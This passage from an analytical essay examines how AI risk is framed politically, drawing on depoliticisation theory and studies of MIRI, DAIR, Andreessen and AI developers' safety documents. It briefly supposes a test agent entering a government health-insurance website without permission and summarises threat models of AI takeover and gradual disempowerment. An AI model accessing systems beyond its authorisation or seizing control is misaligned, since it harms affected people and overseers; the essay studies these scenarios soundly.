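| Limited harm | A software firm's notice that bad data made its hiring tool reject qualified women | DAIR's research philosophy |
| Catastrophic harm | The *Statement on AI Risk* | MIRI's *The Problem*; *Gradual Disempowerment* |

"Limited" describes how many people a harm reaches and whether society can recover from it. It does not mean the harm is small for someone the police arrest because of a false match. Limited harms can also add up, and a critic who expects discrimination to spread through every public service may dispute the row the table puts her in.

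Readers who confuse the severity of a harm with the amount of change needed to address it may think a company has accepted far-reaching change because its leaders speak of extinction. They may also dismiss a demand to change who controls AI because the harm behind it falls short of catastrophe. The burden of a remedy should bear some relation to the size of the harm, but that size doesn't determine how deep the cause is or how much must change to fix it.

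### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts by MIRI and DAIR with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. For each text, they asked what future its authors want, whom they see as winners and losers, what role they give to science, and how much they think people can still influence events.

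MIRI fears that an AI far more capable than people would pursue goals of its own and wipe out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect. Its answers to the four questions are mostly radical. It blames the machines' goals, but it also points out, in a passage Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, that companies are "explicitly trying to achieve goal-oriented behavior in their models" because such behaviour is economically useful. It wants governments to act together and regards the whole course of AI development as open to question. It proposes an international "off switch", a means of halting AI development everywhere.

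In Dryzek's table, MIRI's position resembles "limits and survival". MIRI wants to change the course of AI drastically, but through states, agreements and technical experts. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise this approach for favouring technocratic government and central coordination. MIRI can reasonably reply that if a superhuman AI would kill everyone regardless of who built it, it hardly matters who owns the company that builds it. MIRI's radicalism also depends on its technical judgement that nobody knows how to control such a system. Someone who shared its values but thought researchers were close to a solution could be a moderate.

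DAIR's researchers resemble Dryzek's green radicals. They want the needs of communities, rather than market demand or technical possibility, to determine what people build. They would involve those communities in research from the first idea to publication, and pay them for it. They also insist that people may refuse to build a harmful system even when it is feasible. They want to change the relationship between technology and the people it affects, which central governments could hardly do by decree. This remedy has limited reach, because a research institute's refusal to build a dangerous model does not bind a company with billions to spend.

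Andreessen is harder to place. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he treats regulators and sceptics as the obstacle. His tone is radical and he wants some institutions to change, but the problem he wants to solve is stagnation. He does not offer a moderate framing of AI risk, because he does not accept that the risk is the problem. Douglas found the same difficulty in environmental debate, where Dryzek's four categories leave out people who deny that growth has limits. Douglas therefore placed everyone on a single line from "radical growthism" to "radical limitism", with moderates between them. Dryzek himself has a chapter on a "gray radicalism" that he presents as a backlash. For texts about AI, the simplest solution is to record which problem a writer describes before asking whether the framing is radical.

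Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that each of the three texts offers a single remedy and leaves readers with little reason to look for others. They also conclude that all three are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This second claim seems too strong. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is hardly a fatalist, because the warning is meant to change what happens.

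They would prefer governments to judge AI by its observed effects, try policies on a small scale, revise them, and give injured people ways to complain and get redress. Their remedies are mostly moderate, although they also want the public to help decide where AI belongs, and they reject the idea that its spread is inevitable. They acknowledge the objection that a catastrophe may leave no chance to revise a policy. They compare AI to nuclear power, where regulators improved safety rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, but leave open whether the comparison holds.

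The comparison covers one text per group, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call it a snapshot. DAIR's text is a 2022 statement of how its members do research, Andreessen's is one man's polemic, and MIRI's is a 2025 argument about superhuman AI. Some of the contrasts may therefore come from the type of document or its date. DAIR's researchers might sound less visionary in a reply to a government consultation, and MIRI's might discuss power more in a paper about treaties.

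### Disaster without a rebellious machine

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that needs no sudden seizure of power by an AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI may come to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people do.
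3. Companies and states that keep relying on people will then lose ground to rivals that do not, so there will be strong pressure to replace them.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less cause to listen to its citizens.
5. The effects reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich through AI can influence laws and culture, which makes it harder for people to use politics to regain control.
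6. People could eventually lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever disobeyed its owner.

The last step separates this account from MIRI's. If engineers could make every model do exactly what its owner wanted, they would remove the main danger MIRI fears but not the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues trace that danger to competition and to the way institutions depend on people, so their diagnosis is radical. The danger is also a structural risk, though on a much larger scale than a single arms race or company.

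Kulveit and colleagues' remedies are more mixed. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing income from AI, and making democratic institutions faster and more responsive. Existing governments could do much of that. They also suggest restricting what AI systems may own and call for research into how a whole society, rather than a single model, can stay aligned with human interests. They do not claim to have a complete plan, so the gap between their diagnosis and their remedies may reflect how hard the problem is.

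The fourth step of their argument is open to challenge. Pensioners keep a good deal of political influence after they stop working, because they vote and the law protects them. If obedient AI systems could advise every citizen, people might even defend their interests better than they do now. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting rights have survived alongside an economy that needed most adults to work, and that nobody has seen what happens to those rights when the economy doesn't.

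### One event, three accounts

A description of a single event can be moderate or radical too. For example, an AI company might be testing an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, when the agent gets into a government health-insurance website without permission. If the company says in its public report that an engineer configured the test badly, and promises tighter controls, its framing would be moderate, because it attributes the event to a mistake, makes its own staff responsible for the changes, and doesn't address whether it should be building such agents.

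A parliamentary committee investigating the same event asks why the company could run such a test without telling anyone, why patients learned of it so late, and who should pay for the damage. It recommends a law that requires notification and independent inspection. The committee's account is more political than the company's because it concerns costs and authority, and the committee identifies a deeper cause in the gaps in the law. But its framing is still moderate, because it expects an ordinary statute to solve the problem and takes it for granted that companies will go on developing agents.

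A campaigner might say that companies racing each other will always cut corners on tests, and that no inspection regime can keep up unless the race slows down. This account is radical, unlike one that blames a badly configured test or a gap in the law. All three accounts could be accurate, because these causes can all contribute to one incident, just as several causes contributed to the 2018 Uber crash.

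The accounts also differ because companies and parliaments write them for different purposes. A company investigating an incident has its own logs and can repair its own systems, and its lawyers may advise against speculating about anything else. A parliament can change the law, so its members look for faults that a law could correct. Someone who compares the two should consider what each document was for before attributing the difference to conflicting worldviews.

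### Where the method can go wrong

A selective choice of texts can make a framing look dominant. Douglas started with five opponents of environmental limits whose work he already knew, then added others whom allies or critics had identified. He argues that the exact selection matters little as long as the writers share terms and subjects. That is a fair defence for his aim, which was to understand an outlook from within, but a sample chosen this way would not show how common the outlook is or what most AI companies think.

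Stevenson's procedure gives the researcher less freedom. She collected 451 documents from the two years around the UN's Rio+20 summit in 2012, read 147 of them closely, extracted 270 statements and condensed these to 48. She then invited 173 people connected with the documents to rank the statements, and 40 did. Software grouped people who had ranked them similarly, so the participants' answers showed which beliefs went together. She still used her own judgement to decide the number of groups. She found two plausible but chose three because of what she knew about the debate. The other 133 people she invited might also have answered differently from those who took part.

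An easier safeguard is to set the selection rule before reading anything. A researcher could take every safety framework that a listed set of developers published between two dates, or every government's opening speech at the same summit. Comparing documents of the same type makes the researcher less likely to mistake a difference in genre for a difference in framing. Including texts that seem likely to contradict the researcher's expectations also helps.

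Two careful readers may still give different answers, especially when they have to decide whether a passing reference to competition counts as a cause. Simple agreement can hide the problem. Suppose two people classify 50 passages, each calls 40 moderate and 10 radical, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Agreement of 80% sounds good. But if both had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time on average, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

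κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The two readers agreed that a passage was radical in only 5 of the 15 cases where at least one of them thought so. They would need clearer rules before anyone relied on their count of radical passages.

Researchers can improve agreement by writing down borderline examples, having two people code each text independently, and hiding the author's name where possible. A reader who knows that a paragraph comes from OpenAI may find complacency in it that she would have missed in a university's report. Others can check each decision if researchers publish the passage it was based on. Some disagreement will remain because the text is ambiguous, and reporting that is more honest than forcing a single answer.

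Even a perfect classification of framings cannot establish motive. A company may describe risk as a technical problem because that protects its profits, because its engineers sincerely see it that way, or because engineers happened to write the document, and the wording would be the same in all three cases. Evidence of motive must come from other sources, such as internal messages, lobbying records or what the company does when safety becomes expensive. Showing that a framing influenced policy also takes separate evidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev find ideas like those of their three groups in the policies of several governments, but say it is unclear how the ideas got there and recommend interviewing the people involved.

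## What depoliticisation means and how to recognise it

Depoliticisation happens when a matter open to collective choice stops being decided politically, or comes to look like something nobody has a choice about. A company that describes a risk as technical can have this effect whatever its motive. Critics of the AI industry often accuse it of depoliticisation, but the accusation is hard to prove, partly because scholars have used the word for several different things.

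### From central banks to everyday conversation

*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* recounts that the Swedish sociologist Ulf Himmelstrand, writing about depoliticisation in 1962, saw ideological debate giving way to "a dull, technical discussion about means for promoting goals questioned by none". That is nearly the definition of a technical problem, and if people really do agree on the goals, there is little to object to. Later scholars were more suspicious of depoliticisation because they studied decisions on which people still disagreed.

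Writing in 2001 about the economic policy of Tony Blair's government, the British political scientist Peter Burnham defined depoliticisation as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, calls this definition foundational. The idea is that a government escapes some of the blame for an unpopular decision by giving it to a body that voters cannot remove. In 1997, for example, Blair's government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Borrowers whose mortgage payments went up could no longer blame the Chancellor for that month's decision, although he still chose the inflation target that the Bank had to meet. The decision was still political, because a higher rate helped savers and hurt borrowers.

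In 2006 Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished three tactics politicians use to depoliticise decisions. The institutional tactic is to delegate decisions to an arm's-length body, such as a central bank. The rule-based tactic is to adopt a rule that then seems to make the decision for them, such as the Blair government's "golden rule" that over the economic cycle it would borrow only to invest. Preference-shaping is persuading people that a matter lies beyond politics. Wamsley describes how centre-left governments of that period argued that global financial markets compelled them to adopt the policies investors expected. Flinders and Buller called depoliticisation "arena-shifting" because the politics moves elsewhere rather than disappearing.

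Colin Hay widened the concept in his 2007 book *Why We Hate Politics*. He defines politics as "the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective or social choice", according to openDemocracy's *Why We Hate Politics by Colin Hay*. An issue can be at one of four levels. It belongs to the realm of necessity if people think nobody can do anything about it, to the private sphere if they leave it to individuals, to the public sphere if they argue about it openly, and to the governmental sphere if the state deals with it. Smacking children was long a private matter for parents, then people began to argue about it publicly, and eventually parliaments took it up. Politicisation moves an issue up through these levels and depoliticisation moves it down, as when a government responds to pollution by asking shoppers to buy greener products.

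*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay describes these movements without explaining them, because he traces them to what voters, journalists and politicians believe and leaves out the ideology and power behind those beliefs. The criticism is fair, but the scheme is still useful for description. An analyst can use it to show that a government has left the release of AI models to companies, even though the scheme doesn't explain why.

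Flinders and Matt Wood named the three downward steps in 2014, and Wood summarises them in *Rethinking Depoliticisation* (2014). Governmental depoliticisation happens when ministers delegate decisions. Societal depoliticisation happens when the media, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue, so that it fades from public debate. Discursive depoliticisation happens when people talk about an issue as though it were fate, or as though only one policy were possible. Wood regards immigration, for instance, as depoliticised in this sense if the only policy people consider is to restrict it as far as possible, even if everyone is arguing about it.

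Anthropologists reached a similar idea by watching experts at work. James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) describes how development planners in Lesotho portrayed the country as an isolated farming economy that needed better roads and livestock management, although many households lived on wages from South African mines. This portrayal suited the help the planners could offer, but it left out the labour system that kept people poor. In *The Will to Improve*, a study of Indonesia, Tania Murray Li calls this "rendering technical". Experts define a problem in terms of what they know how to fix and leave out the relations between rich and poor. But Li treats this as something experts attempt, often with good intentions, and that people can resist. Some of the farmers she studied occupied land inside a national park that planners wanted to protect.

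These definitions call for different evidence. Burnham defines depoliticisation as a strategy of government, so a historian might look for evidence that ministers expected to avoid blame. For Hay and Wood, almost anyone can depoliticise an issue, intentionally or not. To show that experts have rendered a problem technical, a researcher needs enough independent knowledge of the problem to notice what the experts have left out.

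### An institute, a threshold and a prediction

Flinders and Buller's three tactics all have counterparts in AI policy. An expert safety institute is an example of the institutional tactic only if ministers use it to answer questions that tests can't settle. For example, if a member of parliament asks whether the country should allow the release of a model that makes fraud much easier, and the minister replies only that the institute has tested the model, the minister is using the institute to avoid a political question. Ministers take nothing from voters by having experts test models, because that work is mostly technical, and an institute that only advises doesn't change who holds the legal power.

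A capability threshold corresponds to the rule-based tactic. It is a level of measured ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, at which a developer must add safeguards. Somebody chose which ability to test, what score triggers the safeguards and what the safeguards are, and left out other possible triggers, such as the number of jobs a model could replace. Yet once the test result is in, the decision seems to follow automatically.

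Flinders and Buller were describing politicians who bind themselves with rules, as they did with the golden rule. Many AI thresholds instead come from companies' own safety frameworks, so no politician gave up a decision when they were written. In Hay's terms, the matter was already in the private sphere, and the threshold may help to keep it there by making a law seem unnecessary to legislators.

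Talk of inevitability is a form of preference-shaping. People who say that powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does are placing it in Hay's realm of necessity, much as ministers once did with globalisation. They may be partly right, since a small country acting alone probably cannot stop frontier AI development. A prime minister who admits this is informing voters. She would be depoliticising the matter if she concluded that nothing was left to decide, because her country could still choose where to use AI, whether to subsidise data centres and whether to support a treaty. Hay's definition requires a genuine choice, so critics have to show that one exists before they object to talk of inevitability.

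### Evidence for and against

| Example | Evidence of depoliticisation | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Expert safety institute | Ministers cite test results when people ask whether a risk is worth taking | Ministers make that judgement themselves, give reasons and sometimes reject the institute's advice |
| Capability threshold | People outside the company or agency cannot find out who chose it or get it changed | A legislature debates the threshold and can alter it |
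| Talk of inevitability | Officials call slower development impossible without examining it | Officials publish the options, including slower development, and explain their choice |

A single remark is rarely enough evidence of depoliticisation. The minister who cites the institute's tests might be relying on a threshold that parliament debated last year and could change tomorrow, in which case she is referring to a political decision already made. If the institute and the company agreed on the threshold in private, the same reply conceals a decision that outsiders cannot challenge. Researchers therefore need to find out who set the standard and who can change it.

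The amount of public discussion can also be misleading. Wood points out that governments may handle a matter at arm's length while the public argues about it fiercely, as with IVF treatment. The amount of newspaper coverage AI receives therefore does not prove whether readers have any influence over it.

Depoliticisation is also harder to recognise in new technology, because the term implies that a matter has been moved out of politics. Parliaments had never decided which language models companies could release, so nobody could take that decision away from them. One solution is to compare frontier AI with a similar case, such as medicines, which companies generally can't sell until a public authority has approved them. The evidence of depoliticisation is stronger if a government considered a similar licence for AI and then accepted a company's promise instead. If nobody in government ever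 considered licensing, it is more accurate to say that the matter was never politicised, which may be just as serious.

### Securitisation, technocracy and capture

Depoliticisation often makes an issue seem dull, whereas securitisation, which means treating an issue as a matter of security, makes it seem alarming. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a political actor presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation or humanity, to justify urgent and exceptional measures. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts it. The term describes how people treat a danger, whether it is real or imaginary.

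Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish this threat-based form from a milder one based on risk. If a model might help hackers attack a power grid, officials who called this a threat would point to a hostile state and might demand secrecy or emergency powers. Officials who called it a risk would look at what makes an attack more likely, and add monitoring and safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials would weigh the cost of protecting the grid against other uses of the money.

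The two researchers looked for these patterns in 25 texts from the US government, American technical organisations, CNN and the New York Times. Both patterns appeared in government documents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly about risk and regulation, while other texts discussed adversaries and military matters. Two texts treated AI as a matter of ordinary politics, including a State Department statement that mentioned neither an enemy nor a future danger. Technical organisations more often described AI as a threat to all of humanity.

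The study is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how common they are. The researchers tagged passages about "security" 1,367 times and "threat" 383 times, but they had chosen the government documents because they discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Documents about schools or hospitals would have produced very different numbers.

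Securitisation can increase politicians' control, the opposite of what Burnham described. If a president puts a secret programme in charge of the most dangerous models, the issue moves to the top of Hay's scale, but citizens know less about it than before. If officials insist that survival leaves only one option, they also depoliticise the issue in Wood's discursive sense. A government can depoliticise AI without mentioning survival, by treating it as a routine question of product standards.

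Technocracy, or rule by experts, describes who holds power. Depoliticisation is a process, and it can leave decisions to markets, companies or apparent fate as easily as to experts. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Depoliticisation may make capture easier because fewer people are watching, but capture can also happen in full public view, and a distant agency that few people have heard of may be fair, so neither proves the other. Proving capture takes evidence of influence, such as a company that drafts its own rules or officials who expect jobs from it.

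### Apocalyptic language

It seems odd to say that a warning about the end of the world could depoliticise anything, since few subjects deserve more argument. Yet the geographer Erik Swyngedouw argued in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) that apocalyptic talk about climate change does exactly this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If climate change threatens humanity as a whole, people appear to be victims together, and differences between those who profit from pollution and those who suffer from it fade from view.
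2. The enemy becomes a thing, carbon dioxide, instead of a way of organising the economy.
3. People afraid of a catastrophe call on existing leaders to act quickly, and so accept those leaders as the right people to deal with it.
4. The leaders respond by managing carbon, for example through emissions trading, and leave the economic order that produced it in place.

The *Statement on AI Risk* fits the beginning of this argument quite well, because its signatories are a mixed group and it names no cause for the risk. A reader could easily conclude that everyone was on the same side and that the experts should be left to solve the problem. But the later steps need not follow. MIRI uses the same warning to argue for its international "off switch", which would change the present course.

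Climate politics provides counterexamples as well. In 2019 school strikers spoke of an emergency and blamed governments and fossil fuel companies by name. Swyngedouw offered an interpretation of climate politics, not a measurement of what frightened people go on to do, so his argument shows how apocalyptic language could depoliticise an issue without showing that it usually does. The effect seems most likely when the speaker leaves out who caused the danger and who should have a say in the response. It could also come from despair. Wood notes that people can discuss climate change at length and still depoliticise it if they imply that nothing can be done. (Whether talk of extinction distracts people from other harms is a separate question.)

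### Four themes in talk about AI

Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, looked for signs of depoliticisation in 31 English-language texts that prominent people had written about AI, most of them from the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They classified 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as presenting several views. By their account, AI had become a political issue in the usual sense, because more people were discussing it and they disagreed more sharply. They then asked whether the discussion made democratic control easier.

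They found four themes. The first, which they call anthropological, concerns what human beings are. Writers compared artificial with human intelligence, which can make it seem natural to replace a person's judgement with a machine's, even when nobody has worked out who is responsible for the machine's mistakes. Enthusiasts and catastrophists also wrote about "humanity" as though AI would affect everyone alike. But workers who might lose their jobs, or people whom a biased system might refuse a loan, have particular interests, and they will find it harder to organise if everyone is assumed to be in the same position.

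The theme of agency concerns who is in control. Some writers described AI as developing by itself and escaping its makers, which leaves the rest of us to adapt or limit the damage. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues use an example from the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli to show that this description omits the people behind AI. When a sexist system rejects a woman's job application, she is subject to the power of the system, the people who wrote it and the people who chose to use it.

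Economic themes divided the camps more clearly. Enthusiasts treated competition between companies as the obvious way to develop AI and saw regulation as an obstacle. Catastrophists wanted regulation, but the researchers complain that this camp wanted it mainly to address threats to human existence and paid less attention to issues such as AI's effects on labour.

The last theme is time. Writers said that AI was advancing ever faster towards a single future, salvation for some and disaster for others, and that people had to act at once. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think this theme conflicts most directly with democracy, because collective decisions take time. In an emergency, people tend to hand power to whoever seems best able to respond. They are likely to hand it to industry when the warning comes from industry.

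They conclude that people use "AI" as a "depoliticising political mechanism". The discussion brings AI into politics, but in a way that narrows what citizens can decide and leaves important choices to a small group. An issue can attract more attention while the public loses influence over it.

Their evidence for the themes is better than their evidence for that effect. They chose influential texts and read them closely, but they did not measure whether citizens or parliaments lost any control as a result. Some of the texts also suggest the opposite. One is the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, which they quote as an example of AI escaping human control. In the quoted passage, however, the laboratories are the ones in an "out-of-control race". Naming the laboratories gives readers someone to hold responsible, and a pause is a proposal that governments could accept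 or refuse.

Their technical argument is also dated. They cite GPT-4's weaker results on programming problems published after its training to show that AI models are far from being human-like agents. They cite its mistakes in arithmetic to counter the hope that larger models will overcome such limits. These results are poor guides to the systems of 2026. Their political argument still holds, because people can disagree about what to do with a technology whether it advances quickly or slowly. But if AI is advancing quickly, slow deliberation has a downside that the researchers largely leave out, and someone who calls for urgency may be describing the situation accurately. A legislature could prepare by deciding in advance who may act in an emergency, for how long, and who must review the decision afterwards.

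### Whether the concept fits any outcome

A sceptic could object that scholars find depoliticisation wherever they look, so the concept explains none of the outcomes it is applied to. Delegating AI to experts counts as the institutional tactic, but ministers who take charge themselves and plead an emergency also count as depoliticising, because their urgency closes down debate. Newspaper silence counts as societal depoliticisation, and a noisy argument about a single policy counts as the discursive kind.

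The complaint has support within the field. Wamsley reports that Burnham criticised the later studies for making the concept all-encompassing. In *Depoliticisation, economic crisis and political management*, Burnham returns to depoliticisation as a strategy of government, building the concept from a few simple assumptions and applying it to crises. Hay defended the early studies in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, arguing that they could already describe how politicising and depoliticising tendencies interact.

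The objection succeeds against anyone who says simply that AI "is depoliticised". A claim about one particular change is still worth making because it can be proved wrong. How much people discuss AI, how wide a range of policies they consider, and how much power elected bodies have over it can change in different directions, so a researcher should say which one she means and what would prove her wrong. For example, if she claims that talk of urgency has left a country's AI policy to its largest companies, she could accept in advance that the claim fails if parliament holds public hearings on a licensing bill and then amends the bill against the companies' wishes.

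### When delegation is legitimate

Even a proven case of depoliticisation may do no harm. Voters let experts decide many things, and would often be worse off if they didn't. Economists made a precise version of this argument for independent central banks. Wamsley, who is sceptical of the argument, traces it to the 1970s and the theory that politicians stimulate the economy before elections in ways that reduce long-term growth.

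A simplified version shows how a promise can fail even if everyone wants low inflation. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and creates jobs for a while, but inflation itself does damage. Suppose the government wants to maximise

W = b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2,

where b is the value it puts on the extra jobs. Once wages are fixed, πᵉ no longer changes, and the best choice for the government is π = b. Workers can foresee this, so they expect inflation of b and ask for higher wages. Nobody is surprised, no extra jobs appear, and W is −b²/2. If b is 4, the country gets 4% inflation and a loss of 8. With a credible promise of zero inflation, the loss would be zero. A government that cannot keep such a promise may therefore do better by giving the decision to a central bank that will.

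A similar problem could arise with AI. Suppose a minister promises to block any model that fails a safety test. When one fails, its maker may threaten to move jobs abroad, while the harm is uncertain and may not come until after the next election. If developers expect her to give way, they have less reason to pay for safeguards. An independent body with the power to refuse a release could make the promise believable. Removing a decision from politicians can therefore strengthen a restriction on companies, which critics overlook when they assume that depoliticisation always suits the industry.

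The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, inflation figures come out every month, and parliament can change the law. Frontier AI has no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, and people still disagree about how much danger is acceptable. If an institute chose the acceptable level by itself, it would be making the kind of decision that the government kept when it gave the Bank control of interest rates.

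Aviation safety is easier to delegate to experts, because passengers and airlines both want to avoid crashes, and everyone can see when one happens. Delegation can still go wrong. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress had kept the power to correct this arrangement, but it investigated and changed the certification rules only after people had died. A catastrophe caused by AI might leave less opportunity to learn from it.

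Delegation may also fail politically even when it works technically. Wamsley connects the rise of populist parties with a reaction against rule by experts, and Hay thinks the spread of depoliticisation has made people contemptuous of politicians and doubtful that formal politics can achieve anything. A safety institute that makes good decisions could also lose its authority if people who dislike those decisions have nobody to complain to. The case for delegating decisions about AI is therefore strongest where elected politicians have set the goal in public, outsiders can check the results, and a legislature can take the power back. Governments can already meet much of that standard when they ask an institute to test for a particular dangerous ability, but they are much further from it when they let the institute or the developer decide how much danger the public should accept.

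## How AI developers describe the problem

Developers make many judgements about acceptable danger, which they explain in safety frameworks, blog posts and essays. They usually present the risk as a technical problem that better tests and safeguards can control. Some of their recent documents fit this description less well. In 2026 Anthropic cited competition between companies as its reason for weakening a safety pledge, and OpenAI asked for compulsory national rules.

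### Who is responsible, and who answers for harm

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines what companies mean by safety, using 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. By July 2025 they had collected 38 updates on policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents. They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem natural.

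In AI developers' documents, responsibility mostly means a duty to prevent future harm, as distinct from accountability, which is the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies spread responsibility widely. They promise to test their own models, ask governments for guidance and expect users not to trust models too much. But they rarely make clear who will face consequences when something goes wrong. A patient given dangerous advice by a chatbot could learn from these documents that companies test for mistakes and that users should be careful, but not who would compensate her.

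Google and Anthropic have also been cautious about new rules. Google recommended that governments change liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails, which puts the burden of proof on people who want the change. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and argued that clumsy rules could discredit the regulation needed to prevent catastrophes.

De and colleagues think the companies also gain authority from the comparisons they choose. Anthropic, for example, has compared tests of AI models with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. But a critic could use these comparisons against the companies, because nuclear operators and aircraft makers need permission from a public regulator, even if their own tests are good.

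The study covers only what three companies say in public, and its authors stress that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise. Most of the Google quotations come from just two documents. The authors count accountability and inclusion as part of safety from the start, so a company that uses the narrower engineering definition was likely to fall short. They did not look at court filings, where disputes over compensation would normally appear. Their finding about accountability is still convincing as a description of what the companies choose to tell the public.

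### Counting words and scoring sentences

A larger but simpler kind of evidence comes from Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, who traced OpenAI's vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words in 424 articles on its website and also searched 180 of its publications. Their annual totals for the web articles include these:

| Word group | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
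|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and most of those used it once. One used it only in a new executive's previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but the word appeared in the text of seven. It appeared in 17.2% of the publications, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. The researchers suggest that OpenAI has more reason to write about ethics when it works with academic partners.

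The 2017 count for "policy" can mislead because OpenAI's writers mostly used the word in a technical sense, for the rule a system learns for choosing its actions, rather than for government policy. The table also gives raw totals, so every word would appear more often in a year when OpenAI published more. It is safer to compare words within a year, and in 2024 the "safe" group appeared almost a hundred times as often as "ethics".

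Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and so gave less attention to questions about society and justice. They also see significant "ethics-washing", meaning the use of ethics to improve a company's reputation without accepting it as a constraint. The first conclusion is plausible, although a writer can discuss unfair treatment at length without using the word "ethics". The second fits their evidence badly, because OpenAI hardly ever mentions ethics and so gains little reputation from it. If OpenAI is "washing" anything, it is more likely to be safety, but showing this would require comparing the company's words with its conduct.

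Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, scored whole sentences instead of single words. The doctrine in his title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He began with 19 powerful executives and investors and chose the seven who had written most substantially about the subject, with two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025. He marked sentences that expressed the doctrine or opposed it, gave the more forceful kinds double weight, and adjusted for length. If P is the score for the doctrine and A the score against it, then

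adherence = P − A, and balance = min(P, A) / (P + A).

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, so its author leans towards the doctrine but gives the other side a fair amount of space. A balance of one half would mean the two sides were equal.

The writers acknowledged some concern about AI in 13 of the 14 texts, but each time they managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns. The strongest opposition to the doctrine came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in his 2023 remarks at the Bletchley summit about the company's safety framework. Pérez-Urbina also found a milder outlook, "benign techno-optimism", in a later essay by Amodei and one by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. Both men expect great things from AI but say institutions must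 steer it.

The scoring favours his thesis in one respect, because a technical remedy counts towards the doctrine even when it is a sensible response to the risk. The pattern he describes is more worrying when an executive offers software for a problem such as concentrated wealth, where people disagree about the goal. He chose the weights himself and seems to have done the coding alone, so nobody knows how much a second reader would have agreed.

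Pérez-Urbina reports that five of the seven writers moved towards the doctrine over time. Sundar Pichai of Google, for instance, was slightly opposed to it in 2020 and strongly in favour by 2025. But two texts per person are too few to establish a trend. Sam Altman's texts, both from 2024, got very different scores, and Pérez-Urbina accepts that the audience and the occasion may explain such differences. Three of the seven writers are investors, so only eight of the fourteen texts come from people who run companies that develop AI.

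### From a worry to a release decision

A safety framework has to tell staff what to do about a risk, such as the possibility that their model could help a small group spread a deadly disease. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a voluntary framework that mainly covers catastrophic risks. The two people with the most power under it are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who implements the policy.

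| Step | Question | Who settles it at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability category | Which dangers does the policy cover? | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust |
| Threshold | How capable can a model be before it needs more protection? | The same people |
| Evaluation | Has this model reached the threshold? | The company's experts, with internal reviewers and sometimes outside ones |
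| Safeguard | How much protection is enough? | Staff design it, and the chief executive and the officer judge the assessment |
| Release decision | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | The chief executive and the officer, and in some cases the board and the trust too |

The trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to help Anthropic keep to its public-benefit mission.

The first step is the most political, because a danger outside the categories is not considered in the later steps. Anthropic's categories are ordinary chemical and biological weapons, new and far deadlier ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with other harms under separate policies. The disease would fall into one of the first two categories, but widespread unemployment would not fall into any.

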